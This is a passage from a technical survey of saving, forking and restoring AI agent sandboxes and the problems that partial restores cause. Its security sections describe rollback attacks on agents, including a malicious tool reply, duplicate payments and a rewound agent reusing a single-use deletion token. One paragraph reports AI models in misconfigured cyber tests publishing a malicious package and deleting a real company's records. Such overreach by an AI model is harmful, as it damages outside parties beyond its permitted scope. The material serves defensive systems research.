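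The 84.1-fold speed-up applies only to copying. Most of a full MAGE run is spent calculating the chip's wiring, which takes minutes per attempt, so faster copying would speed up the whole run much less.

The other workload, EvoDRC, better shows the effect on a whole task. It repairs places where a chip's layout breaks manufacturing rules, and it normally starts a new KLayout process to check each candidate. Forking a prepared KLayout process instead made ten rounds of repair 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast on small layouts and 8.0 to 9.7 times as fast on three larger ones. For the largest, the time fell from 23.7 to 2.5 hours. The layouts, error reports and repair decisions matched those from the conventional method.

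All these tests replayed fixed tool commands without a language model, so they exclude the time an agent would spend waiting for the model's replies. Guo, Zhang and colleagues compared TimeTravelContainer only with saved Innovus files and fresh KLayout launches. They argue that microVM forks are too slow for such programs because they write the guest's whole memory to storage, but this objection applies less to incremental snapshots like AgentENV's.

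### The price of reimplementing Linux

A program running in gVisor can use only the Linux features that gVisor reimplements. In return, the sandbox is harder to escape than an ordinary container, because an attacker has to break through both the Sentry and the host's kernel. TimeTravelContainer's branches have separate process trees, files and network stacks, but one background program serves them all and manages their shared memory, so a fault in that program could affect every branch.

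In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often the reimplementation causes problems. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. The researchers ran 74,379 test cases from ten coding datasets in both gVisor and ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the researchers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

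One of these problems affected tmux, a program that many agents use to keep a terminal open. gVisor changed a data field that Linux leaves alone, so tmux checked a closed file in an endless loop. This used 96.6% of a processor core in each sandbox, compared with almost nothing in an ordinary container. gVisor also lacked an operation for copying data between files, so tests of the file-sharing program Syncthing failed regardless of the agent's code.

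Some tests failed more often in gVisor even though gVisor behaved correctly. One Android project deleted a build directory while another part of the build was still writing to it. The same build failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, but gVisor's slower system calls made the two operations more likely to overlap. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend running every failed test in an ordinary container before attributing the failure to gVisor.

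The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ between datasets. All 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks passed in ordinary containers, while in gVisor 94.38% passed before the fixes and 97.75% afterwards, leaving two that still failed. Tan and colleagues tested ordinary gVisor sandboxes, so these results don't show whether a program keeps working correctly after TimeTravelContainer forks it.

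## What goes wrong when only part of the state is restored?

When a mechanism saves only part of a sandbox's state, restoring into a new sandbox loses the rest. Restoring inside a running sandbox leaves the unsaved state as it is, which is safe only if it hasn't changed since the save. CRIU refuses to save some state unless the user sets an option. The table covers the usual case, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and the harness keeps the conversation separately.

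| Mechanism | Files in the repository | Other files | Running processes | Connections and terminals with one end outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewinding the conversation | Assumed unchanged | Assumed unchanged | Assumed unchanged | Assumed unchanged |
| `git reset --hard` | Saved, if tracked | Assumed unchanged | Assumed unchanged | Assumed unchanged |
| `docker commit` and a new container | Saved | Saved, except in volumes | Lost | Lost |
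| CRIU alone | Assumed unchanged | Assumed unchanged | Saved | Refused by default |
| CRIU with a filesystem snapshot | Saved | Saved | Saved | Refused by default |
| Firecracker snapshot without the disk | Assumed unchanged | Assumed unchanged | Saved | Usually lost |
| Firecracker snapshot with the disk | Saved | Saved | Saved | Usually lost |
| DeltaBox | Saved | Saved, if DeltaFS manages them | Saved | Assumed unchanged |

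Lost state usually causes an error soon. If the web server is gone, the next request to it fails. A problem is harder to notice when a mechanism wrongly assumes that some state hasn't changed, because the state is still there and commands that use it still run.

### Old files with a live process

Suppose the agent in the running example fixes the bug in `views.py` and restarts the web server, which loads the corrected code into memory. The harness then runs `git reset --hard` so that the agent can try a different fix. The file contains the bug again, but unless the server reloads changed files automatically, it still runs the corrected code. The agent now makes a useless change somewhere else, sends a test request and gets the right answer. The harness records the second fix as a success, and the bug returns when someone restarts the server.

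Common agent setups can restore only part of the state. Dong and colleagues describe frameworks that keep a program running inside the sandbox to execute the agent's commands, so that context survives between commands. A rollback in such a framework undoes the file edits but not the changes in that program's memory.

Databases cause the same problem. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), a position paper from Columbia University, describes an agent that has loaded data into a database, inspected its table layout from a Python session and now wants to try other layouts. If the harness branches only the database, the Python session still has the old layout in memory and may query columns that don't exist in the branch. If the harness branches only the Python session, every branch stays connected to the same database, and a layout change made in one appears in all the others.

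### An old process with new files

The opposite mismatch occurred in the `jobs.txt` example, where a restored loop repeated two jobs and skipped two others because the agent had sorted the file in the meantime. Software upgrades can cause it too. Python reads a module from disk when a program first imports it, then uses the copy in memory. Suppose a harness saves a Python process that has loaded half of a statistics library, the agent upgrades the library, and the harness restores the process but not the files. When the program imports the other half, Python loads the new version of it alongside the old version of the first half. The import may fail because a function has moved, or it may succeed and the program may produce slightly different numbers.

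Planarian and DeltaBox prevent this by restoring the matching files before they let a restored process continue.

### A context that describes lost work

Suppose the harness restores the running example from a `docker commit` after the fifth command. The conversation still contains the command that started the web server, but the server is no longer running. The agent edits `views.py`, sends a request and gets "connection refused". The conversation has no record of the restore, so the most plausible explanation is that the edit crashed the server. The agent may then undo a correct fix.

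Notes that a harness deliberately keeps after a rollback can also mislead the agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that got stuck after picking up a hand towel. The rollback correctly returned it to a point before it had the towel, but its notes from earlier failures no longer fitted the choices available. They advised against the cloth, which was the right object, and the agent went straight back to the towel.

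Planarian leaves the conversation intact and, after each rollback, adds a message describing the rollback, the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts from that point. Guo and colleagues report that an agent playing Mario scored 15 times as high with Planarian as without any state management. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the message from the benefit of going back.

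A harness can also be designed so that restoring files is enough. Liu and colleagues ban background processes in SPROUT, so they only need to save the disk and the conversation.

### One crash per task

Wu and colleagues measured how often partial restores make an agent fail. Their system, Crab, aims to save only what a later recovery needs, and they compared it with simpler methods on three combinations of agent and benchmark. Claude Code and iFlow-cli, another coding agent, worked on Terminal-Bench, and SWE-agent worked on SWE-bench. For each combination, the test had these steps:

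1. The researchers randomly chose 100 tasks that the agent could solve without a crash.
2. They recorded the model's replies and commands from a successful run.
3. They replayed the recording and crashed the sandbox once, at a random point.
4. They recovered the sandbox with one of the methods and replayed the rest.
5. They applied the benchmark's own criterion for success.

| Recovery method | Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent, SWE-bench |
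|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Chat and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Save everything every turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring only the files was always enough on SWE-bench because the agent there almost never left a process running, and the benchmark grades only the final code change. Terminal-Bench tests the sandbox itself, and commands in its tasks often depend on a program that an earlier command started.

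Only 99 of iFlow-cli's 2,063 turns, or about one per task on average, changed which processes were running or what they had in memory, yet 58% of the tasks failed when the processes were missing. If an agent starts a database in turn 5, a crash at any later point stops it, and every command that needs it then fails.

Restoring only the chat usually fails on SWE-bench too, because the new sandbox lacks the edits made before the crash. In the few runs that succeeded, presumably the crash came early or the agent had only read files in the lost turns.

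### Recorded commands and live models

The 100-task test replayed fixed commands, so nothing could react to a missing server. A live model might notice that the server was missing and restart it. Wu and colleagues examined this in the 50-task study mentioned earlier, which used Terminal-Bench and the model iFlow-ROME.

| Recovery method | Recorded commands | Live model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 6% | 28% |
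| Chat and files | 48% | 34% |
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files raised the number of solved tasks from 3 to 24 with recorded commands, but only from 14 to 17 with a live model, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. So the live model did worse than the recording when it had the files but not the processes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model detecting missing state and trying to repair it, which moves the sandbox even further from the original run. The same model solved all 50 tasks when restarted from the beginning, so bad luck in a second run doesn't easily explain the failures.

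Agents also restore only part of the state when they clean up after themselves. In one Terminal-Bench run, Claude Code had to start a Linux system in the emulator QEMU and make its login prompt available on port 6665. It tried six times to undo its mistakes, which took 17 of its 52 steps. In some of those steps, it repeatedly tried to kill an old QEMU process that still occupied the port. Wu and colleagues estimate that replacing each cleanup with a one-second restore would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds. This assumes that the agent would have used a rollback tool at the right moments.

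### How Crab decides what to save

Crab runs on the host and requires no changes to the agent. It places a proxy between the agent and the language model, because a new request to the model means that the previous turn's commands have finished. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The proxy logs the agent's request and forwards it to the model.
2. While the model generates its reply, Crab checks what has changed since the last checkpoint.
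3. Crab saves nothing, the files, the processes, or both. It uses ZFS for files and CRIU for processes.
4. If the reply arrives before the save has finished, the proxy holds it back until then.

A component called the Inspector does the checking in step 2. For files, it uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. These programs observe the system calls that create, delete, rename and write files. For processes, the Inspector checks whether any have started or ended since the last checkpoint, then reads the soft-dirty bits of those still running to see whether their memory has changed.

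The Inspector looks for lasting changes. Every shell command starts a short-lived process, and many commands create temporary files and then delete them. If each of these counted as a change, Crab would have to save state after almost every turn.

Crab can combine files and processes from different turns into one checkpoint. Suppose it saves both at turn 0, and turn 1 changes only files. The checkpoint for turn 1 then contains the new files and the processes from turn 0. If turn 2 only prints a file, the same checkpoint remains valid.

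Most turns were like turn 2. Crab saved nothing after 87% of Claude Code's turns, 70% of iFlow-cli's and 75% of SWE-agent's. It saved processes after 8% of Claude Code's turns, 5% of iFlow-cli's and almost none of SWE-agent's.

Wu and colleagues checked the Inspector against labels they assigned by hand to all 2,063 iFlow-cli turns. It found all 99 turns with process changes and raised no false alarms for the others. It also found all 575 turns with file changes, but wrongly flagged 34 more. The Inspector records that a file changed without comparing its contents, so it raises a false alarm when, for example, a command adds text to a file and then removes it. A false alarm mainly causes an extra file snapshot, which takes a few tens of milliseconds.

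### "ab" or "abb"

Claude Code and iFlow-cli ran inside the sandbox in these tests. Crab ignores the agent program when it looks for changes, because the program's memory changes every turn and tracking it would force Crab to save processes every turn. As a result, the agent program's saved memory can be older than the files in the same checkpoint.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the danger with two commands:

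1. The agent runs `echo "a" > foo`, which creates a file containing "a". Crab saves the processes after turn 2, including the agent program.
2. In turn 3, the agent runs `echo "b" >> foo`, which appends "b". Only a file has changed, so Crab saves only the files. Ignoring line breaks, `foo` now contains "ab".
3. The sandbox crashes in turn 4, and Crab restores the files from turn 3 and the agent program from turn 2.
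4. The restored agent program has no record of turn 3, so it sends the model the same request as before.

If the model repeated its earlier reply, the agent would append "b" a second time and `foo` would contain "abb". Crab prevents this by recognising the repeated request and answering it from the log. It keeps doing so until the agent program's state matches the files, and none of the finished commands run again.

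An agent running outside the sandbox survives a sandbox crash, but it may be left waiting for a command that never returns. Crab logs each command before sending it to the sandbox. After a crash, it restores the last checkpoint, which contains no trace of the unfinished command, and sends the command again. The agent then receives a normal result.

### What the detector could miss

The Inspector missed nothing in the labelled turns, but these included only 99 process changes, so its true miss rate for such changes could still be as high as about 3%. The labelled turns also all come from one agent on one benchmark, and any change that both the Inspector and the labellers overlooked would count as correctly ignored.

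Crab's Inspector could miss some changes. A program can map a file into its memory and edit it there without making a system call for each write, as some databases do. If the program then exits before the turn ends, the Inspector has neither a write call nor the program's memory from which to detect the edit. It might also miss permission changes, which aren't among Wu and colleagues' examples of tracked operations. Agents often run `chmod +x` to make a script executable, and if Crab skipped that turn, the script would no longer run after a restore.

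A restore can also fail when it combines files and processes saved at different turns. Suppose the web server has a log file open when Crab saves the processes, and the agent then deletes the log while the server is idle. Because the server's memory hasn't changed, Crab saves only the files. A later restore fails because CRIU can't find the log.

Even files and processes from the same turn can disagree if a background program keeps writing between the two saves.

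Reused process IDs could cause errors in a detector as well as in CRIU. Guo and colleagues point out that a new process inherits clean soft-dirty bits from the process that forked it, so a detector that compared only IDs and dirty bits could treat a new process with a reused ID as the older process, unchanged. Linux normally reuses an ID only after going through all the others, so this should be rare within a single turn.

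Crab recovered all 300 runs in the crash tests, which gives some reassurance about these cases. But each run had only one crash, and the benchmark's tests check only the parts of the sandbox that matter for the task.

### Saving everything on a crowded host

A harness could avoid all these detection problems by saving everything every turn. This works well with a few sandboxes per machine but badly with many. Wu and colleagues ran between 16 and 96 sandboxes on a 128-core machine with fast local disks. The table gives the median time in seconds for Claude Code to finish a Terminal-Bench task. Every column except the first includes one crash and recovery.

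| Sandboxes on the machine | No crash, nothing saved | Crab | Everything saved every turn | Restart from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 | 108 | 107 | 160 |
| 32 | 106 | 108 | 146 | 166 |
| 64 | 111 | 111 | 340 | 169 |
| 96 | 126 | 127 | 476 | 201 |

With 96 sandboxes, saving everything made the tasks take 3.78 times as long as in the first column. With 64 or more sandboxes, starting again from scratch was faster than saving progress every turn.

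The slowdown comes from writing process memory to disk. In a separate test, 16 simultaneous CRIU dumps of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds. With 64 simultaneous dumps, the time rose to 7.8 seconds at 128 MB each and 47.4 seconds at 1 GB each. Wu and colleagues cite measurements showing that a typical agent program uses about 185 MB of memory, with bursts above 4 GB when it runs tools. On SWE-bench, by contrast, saving everything added almost no overhead, even with 96 sandboxes, because there was hardly any process state to save.

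Crab's saves took 0.1 seconds at the median and 1 second at the 99th percentile. Nearly all the slow ones were process dumps. Claude Code's model typically took 3.1 seconds to reply, so most saves finished before the agent needed to continue. When many sandboxes need to save at once, Crab prioritizes those whose replies have already arrived. With 96 sandboxes, the median task lost no time to waiting, and 95% of tasks lost no more than 3.65% of their running time.

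This low overhead depends on slow model replies. When Wu and colleagues cut reply times to between 20% and 60% of the original, Crab could no longer hide all of the delay from saving, although its priority rule reduced the median delay by up to 41.6% compared with handling saves in order of arrival. A harness with a much faster model would need faster process saves, such as DeltaBox's template processes.

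Crab also worked on spot machines. In tests with slower network storage and one to five interruptions per task, the median time to save and restore a sandbox was 0.71 seconds. The interruptions lengthened the median task by 0.45% to 3.01%, provided a replacement machine was ready within the 60-second notice period. Training systems can also save tokens by branching from the same checkpoints.

### Why a lost terminal matters

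A restore can leave out the terminal even when it includes files and processes. Columbia's DAPLab research group has since renamed its checkpoint-lite tool Waypoint and built an interface called StateFork around it. StateFork gives a harness the same commands for running, saving and restoring a sandbox with Docker, Podman (a container tool similar to Docker), CRIU, Firecracker, gVisor or Waypoint, so researchers can compare these methods without rewriting the agent.

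An interactive shell reads from one end of a pseudo-terminal, and the harness writes to the other. The terminal also has to work after a restore, so saving only the shell process isn't enough. *StateFork-Waypoint*, a project page by one of the developers, calls this the hardest part of the work. Waypoint treats the terminal session as part of the sandbox and saves it with the files and processes.

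In DAPLab's example code, a harness activates a Python environment called `myenv`, prepares some data and runs `export MODE=debug`. It takes a snapshot, tries fix A, restores the snapshot and tries fix B. If the restore brings back the files but opens a new shell, fix B runs with the system's default Python and without `MODE`. Fix B may then fail because a package is missing, even if it is correct. The two fixes' scores are then not comparable, because only fix A ran in the prepared environment.

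DAPLab used StateFork to run the same tree search on Terminal-Bench with several methods. For comparison, it also ran the agent 20 times from the start of each task and kept the best attempt.

| Method | What it restores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate attempts | The starting files | Under 30% solved after more than two hours |
| Tree search with Docker | Files | About the same as separate attempts |
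| Tree search with Podman and CRIU | Files and process memory | Worse |
| Tree search with Waypoint | Files, process memory and terminal session | Matched separate attempts in under 10 minutes, then exceeded them |

Podman with CRIU restored more state than Docker but gave worse results. DAPLab's explanation is that Podman's checkpoints took longer and that the missing terminal session confused the agent. The comparison measures how many tasks an agent solves in a given time, so it can't show how much each problem contributed.

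Earlier measurements suggest that speed alone could explain much of the gap. In *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) timed one save and restore with each method. With 2 GB of changed memory, Podman with CRIU took 18.2 seconds and checkpoint-lite took 1.8. With 2 GB of changed files, they took 26.6 and 4.6 seconds, and Docker took 6.9. A search that goes back dozens of times would lose many minutes with Podman. To isolate the terminal's effect, researchers could slow Waypoint to Podman's speed or compare the methods after the same number of steps.

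Waypoint's developers ran both the benchmark comparison and these timings. Wu and colleagues' crash tests support the general point that missing processes make Terminal-Bench tasks fail, but the tests didn't cover terminals separately.

### What Inspect saves and omits

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), accepts an incomplete restore for the sake of simplicity. AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes a feature for evaluations that run for hours or days and might crash. By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint after every 500,000 tokens, but evaluators can set the interval in turns or minutes instead. Inspect always waits for the current turn to end before saving.

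| Inspect saves | Inspect omits |
|---|---|
| The agent's messages and other registered state | Running processes and their memory |
| Files in the sandbox user's home directory, or in other chosen directories | Files everywhere else |
| The evaluation's own event history and stored data | Open sockets and running tools |
| Tokens, time and cost used so far | Any directory named `.cache`, even inside a chosen directory |

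After a crash, Inspect starts a new sandbox, runs the task's setup script and copies the saved files back. In the running example, the repository would return if it was in the home directory. A package installed in a system directory, the web server and `PORT` would be missing, though they would still appear in the conversation. The saved directories must also be the ones that hold the agent's work. If evaluators choose directories themselves, their list replaces the home directory, so they have to include it if they still need it.

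The `.cache` rule could cause an agent to lose a large language model it has downloaded, because some popular tools store downloads in `.cache` by default. The agent would have to download the model again, which may be impossible if the task has since cut off internet access.

Inspect also won't restore certain files for security reasons, because it writes restored files into the new sandbox with administrator rights. One example is a setuid program, which runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. If an agent builds one in a saved directory, as it might in a hacking task, Inspect can't resume that attempt at all. It also can't resume an attempt if the list of saved directories changes between the crash and the retry.

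When a checkpoint fails, Inspect by default logs a warning and continues the evaluation, so the evaluator could lose more work than expected in a later crash. Evaluators can set a limit on consecutive failures, which can be zero.

UK AISI leaves the agent to cope with missing processes. This should rarely matter for tasks that only edit files. For tasks with background services, a resumed attempt, unlike an uninterrupted one, also tests whether the agent can recognise and repair a damaged environment. Wu and colleagues' live model solved only 34% of its tasks in a similar situation, although their test restored all the files and Inspect restores only some. Inspect's log marks events from before a crash, so evaluators can compare the scores of resumed and uninterrupted attempts.

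## Which effects can no sandbox restore undo?

Even a restore that brings back every file, process and terminal does not undo effects outside the sandbox. In the running example, the agent logged in to an issue tracker on someone else's machines. Suppose it then posts a comment saying that the bug is fixed. If the harness rolls the sandbox back to just before the agent posted, the comment stays on the tracker, where people may already have read it.

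Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, a security study of rollback in agent systems, treat the outside world as a separate part of the state. The environment e then consists of a local part l, which the harness can save, and an outside part w, which it can't. If the harness saves after turn 3 and rolls back after turn 8, the agent continues from

(l₃, w₈, h₃)

This combination may never have existed in the original attempt.

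### What lies outside

The agent itself causes some of the difference between w₃ and w₈. It may have written rows to a remote database, sent emails, bought something or started a cloud server. Its requests also count towards rate limits. If a service allows 1,000 requests an hour and a failed attempt used 900, the next branch has 100 left for that hour, which it shares with any parallel branches on the same account.

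A restore also can't undo changes outside the sandbox that the agent didn't cause. While the harness keeps the snapshot, a saved login token can expire, a web page can change, and a new package release can come out, which `pip install` may then fetch. The language model is often a remote service too, and if its provider updates it, the restored context h₃ goes to a different policy π.

Even a complete snapshot of a sandbox can't restore what has changed outside it. Wu, Li and colleagues tested five systems on 347 tasks by rolling each run back to a random checkpoint. E2B, which saves both files and memory, had no missing or inconsistent state inside the sandbox. But in 55 of its 241 Terminal-Bench runs, the restored state depended on something outside the sandbox that had since changed. Effects that the agent had caused and then lost track of were rarer, occurring in 40 of 1,735 runs across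 all systems. The benchmarks contain few tasks that use outside services, so agents that handle mail or payments would probably have these problems more often.

A command repeated after a restore can also act on the wrong target if an outside service has changed since the checkpoint. In one of the study's demonstrations, the coding assistant Cline sets up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. The mail service applies each command to whichever mailbox is selected. Cline saves a checkpoint, creates the forwarding rule and selects a real mailbox for a read-only check. A malicious tool makes the check fail, and the user restores the conversation to the checkpoint. Cline creates the rule again, but the real mailbox is still selected, so the service starts forwarding real emails. Naming the mailbox in every request would have prevented this.

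### Which requests are safe to repeat?

After a rollback, an agent often resends some of its earlier requests. A request is idempotent if sending it twice leaves the service in the same state as sending it once.

| Request | What a second one does |
|---|---|
| Read issue 12 | Nothing, apart from using up the rate limit |
| Set issue 12 to "closed" | Nothing, if it is still closed |
| Add a comment to issue 12 | Adds a duplicate comment |
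| Start a cloud server | Starts a second server, which also costs money |
| Transfer $500 | Transfers another $500 |

Repeating even an idempotent request after a restore can do damage if someone else has acted in the meantime. For example, if the agent closed an issue and a colleague has since reopened it, the repeated request closes it again.

Many services let a client safely repeat a risky request by attaching an idempotency key, a unique ID for that request. If a second request arrives with the same ID, the service returns the first result without acting again. This works only if the repeated request has the same ID as the original.

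### One transfer, two payments

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a restored agent can get past a bank's check for duplicate transfer IDs. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob.

| Step | What the agent's context contains | What the bank has paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness saves a checkpoint | An instruction to pay Bob | Nothing |
| 2. The agent generates ID A and sends the transfer | A completed transfer | $500 under A |
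| 3. The agent requests a receipt from Bob's service, and the malformed reply crashes it | Nothing, because the agent has stopped | $500 under A |
| 4. The harness restores the checkpoint | An instruction to pay Bob | $500 under A |
| 5. The agent generates ID B and sends the transfer | A completed transfer | $1,000 under A and B |

If an agent repeats a bank transfer after a restore, the second transfer can have a new ID, so the bank accepts it even though its duplicate check works correctly. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word doesn't guarantee the same ID, because small rounding differences on GPUs can change its output. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. Duplicate payments occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

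A harness could generate the ID before the checkpoint, so the restored agent sends the same one. But every branch from that checkpoint would then share the ID, as cloned microVMs can, and a service could treat two different orders as one. The harness therefore has to keep the ID when it retries an action and replace it when it starts a branch that may act differently.

Wu, Li and colleagues produced a double payment in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph saves its state after each completed step, and in their workflow one step both sent the payment and fetched the receipt. When fetching the receipt failed, LangGraph had no record of the payment, so it reran the whole step and sent the payment again.

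Changing the order of payment and checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. If the harness records a payment after sending it, a crash in between leads to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash in between makes the restored agent assume the payment was made and never send it. Wu, Li and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record in each. 90 workflows went wrong when the action came first, and 93 when the record came first. These figures cover only crashes at that point, and the experiment didn't measure how often they happen. Crab also risks repeating an action when it reissues an unfinished command that has already reached an outside service.

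A rollback can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' scenarios, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a malicious employee rewinds the agent to a point when it still had the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. It failed when the server kept a list of used tokens, because the rollback did not affect that list.

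### Moving the service into the snapshot

If the harness runs its own copy of a service, it can restore the service along with the sandbox. The *WebArena* benchmark (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests web agents on working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a GitLab server. It uses copies because live websites block bots and change unpredictably, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly over time.

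Each WebArena site has its own Docker image, which includes the site's database. To reset a site, the harness deletes its container and starts a new one, which removes every order or post the agent made. A reset takes between a few seconds and a minute, and tasks that only read information don't need one. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a toolkit that automates the reset between agents, so that one agent's changes, such as edits to a user profile, don't affect the next agent.

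Training requires many more resets than evaluation. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), one WebArena shop container uses several gigabytes of storage and takes tens of seconds to start. WEBSERV cuts the start time to under a second by copying only changed disk blocks instead of whole files. It can also clone running containers, so a search can return to a point partway through a task. The harness would have to save the website and the agent's sandbox at the same moment to keep the branch consistent.

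Copies of large sites take up a lot of space. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on different versions of websites, reports that WebArena's copy of Wikipedia is 89 GB, so six versions would need about half a terabyte. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses purpose-built websites that store their task data as JSON. The harness can load a prepared state into a site, and task authors can inspect, edit and save it.

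Self-hosting works only for services that someone can copy or rebuild. A harness can run its own GitLab server but not a real bank. Copies are also incomplete. WebArena's map, for example, covers only the northeastern United States.

### Branching a database

When the outside service is a database that the developers control, they can give each branch its own version. Ordinary database transactions can undo changes, but they don't let an agent keep many alternative versions and switch between them. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, tested databases designed for this, which share unchanged data between branches in different ways:

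- Neon keeps a log of all changes. A new branch starts at a chosen position in that log and shares unchanged pages with its parent.
- Dolt stores data in a tree and identifies each piece by its content, so branches can share identical pieces. It can also compare and merge branches.
- Xata runs ordinary PostgreSQL on storage that copies disk blocks only when they change.

None of the databases supported all the agent workloads at scale. Neon read and wrote data with almost no slowdown, but it was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Dolt handled branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

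*Agentic Data Environments* reports that Neon completed only 3% of a 1,000-step tree search because it limits how many branches can exist at once. Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version completed 17% before the two-hour limit. Developers usually create a few branches and keep them for a long time, whereas a search creates hundreds or thousands and soon discards most of them.

As in the earlier Python example, the harness also has to connect each copied process to its own database branch.

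### Simulating a service

If developers cannot copy or branch a service, they can have a language model imitate it. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) does this for APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service. For each call, the simulating model receives the API's documentation, the call's parameters, and earlier calls with their simulated results, so if the agent creates an order, later replies can include it. Another model checks whether each reply follows the rules.

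The state of such a service is text, so the harness can roll it back by shortening the history, as it can with a conversation. The service sends no messages to real customers and moves no money.

Simulated replies may be wrong. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) compared two simulators on 200 recorded calls, scoring each reply from 0 to 100 on how closely its wording matched the real one. A simulator trained on recorded calls of this kind scored 84.9, while a general one scored 27.1. If a branch leads the agent to make unfamiliar requests, the simulator has to rely on its general ability, which was much weaker.

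### Replaying recorded responses

Recorded responses are real, but they exist only for requests someone has already made. Suppose an agent searched the issue tracker for "login error" and the harness recorded the reply. A branch is meant to let the agent act differently, so the agent might search for "session timeout" instead, and the harness would have no recorded reply for that search.

Sometimes even the same request needs a different reply. If the agent closes issue 12 in the new branch, a list of open issues should no longer include it. The recorded list still includes it, because the original agent left the issue open.

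In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of changing replies by using only services that require no login and keep no state between calls. After they also removed trivial and poorly described services, 240 of about 3,000 remained. They recorded a strong model's calls to these services, then trained and tested a smaller model on the recordings. Live services would have been unreliable for this because their data changes and they limit repeated requests.

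New requests were still common. In 16 evaluations with a total of 124,765 calls, the recording system responded as follows:

| Response to the agent | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Recorded reply to exactly the same request | 33.1% |
| Recorded reply to a request with the same meaning | 18.4% |
| New reply that a model wrote from similar recordings | 13.8% |
| Error, because no recording was close enough | 34.7% |

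Almost half of the calls therefore had no suitable recorded reply. Lu and colleagues argue that the errors mostly affected mistaken requests, since 66.8% of calls in failed attempts differed greatly from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful attempts. But an agent that finds a valid new approach can still get an error, and training could then discourage that approach.

Other benchmarks try to answer every request. *StableToolBench* (2024) looks for a recorded response first, then calls the real service, and uses a simulator if the service is unavailable. It saves each new response for later attempts. Calling the real service is safe for a weather forecast, but for a purchase it would cause the effect that the recording should prevent. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a travel-planning benchmark with over 250,000 recorded results, instead uses similar recordings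 when it has no exact match.

### Delaying, logging and compensating

When an agent has to use the real service, the harness can hold back its outgoing requests until the search has chosen a branch. If eight branches each write an email to a customer, the harness sends only the one from the chosen branch. This works only when the agent can continue without a reply, so the harness can't delay a login or a purchase whose order number the agent needs for its next step. A crash while the harness is sending the requests can cause the same duplicates as before.

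Zheng and colleagues propose another approach, in which a program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible action in a log that a rollback doesn't erase. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the agent paid Bob $500 before the restore and tries to make the same payment under a new ID, the program returns the recorded result without contacting the bank. If the agent tries to pay someone else instead, the program blocks the request until the agent or its operator explicitly starts a new branch. They haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or that an attacker could trick it.

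A log also helps with compensating actions, such as refunding a payment or shutting down a server. Wu, Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates a new access key for a cloud service and crashes before noting its ID. After the rollback, the agent creates another key, and the first stays active but untracked. To revoke the first key, the harness needs a record of it outside the restored state.

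A compensating action adds a second effect and may not fully reverse the first. A refund returns the money but leaves two entries in the bank's records, and a correction can't make someone forget an email they have read.

The operator may also have no access to the affected systems. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four cybersecurity tests that should have run without internet access but reached real systems because of a misconfiguration. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company. Resetting the sandboxes could not remove the package from those systems or bring back the company's records.

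## What does it cost to branch many trajectories, and what does it save?

A harness that branches from a saved state doesn't have to run the earlier turns again. Suppose N attempts share a prefix of P turns and then continue separately for C turns each. Starting every attempt from the beginning takes N(P + C) turns. Running the prefix once and branching from it takes P + NC turns, plus the time for saves and restores.

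With a shared prefix of P = 40 turns, continuations of C = 20 turns and N = 16 attempts, restarting takes 16 × 60 = 960 turns, and branching takes 40 + 16 × 20 = 360. Branching saves 600 turns because it runs the prefix once instead of 16 times. As the number of branches grows, the fraction of turns saved approaches P/(P + C), which is two-thirds here. If the harness branched at turn 5 of the same 60-turn attempts, that limit would be one-twelfth.

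Which turn to branch from is often clear only after a failure, so the harness has to save after every turn. In this example, that means 40 saves and 16 restores for the shared prefix, which would take about 50 seconds at the speeds Dong and colleagues measured for E2B. The 600 avoided turns would take 33 minutes at the median turn time of 3.34 seconds that Wu and colleagues recorded on Terminal-Bench, so even slow snapshots are worthwhile here. Snapshot speed matters more in a tree search, where C can be a single turn and each new turn may need its own save and restore.

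### Turns and tokens

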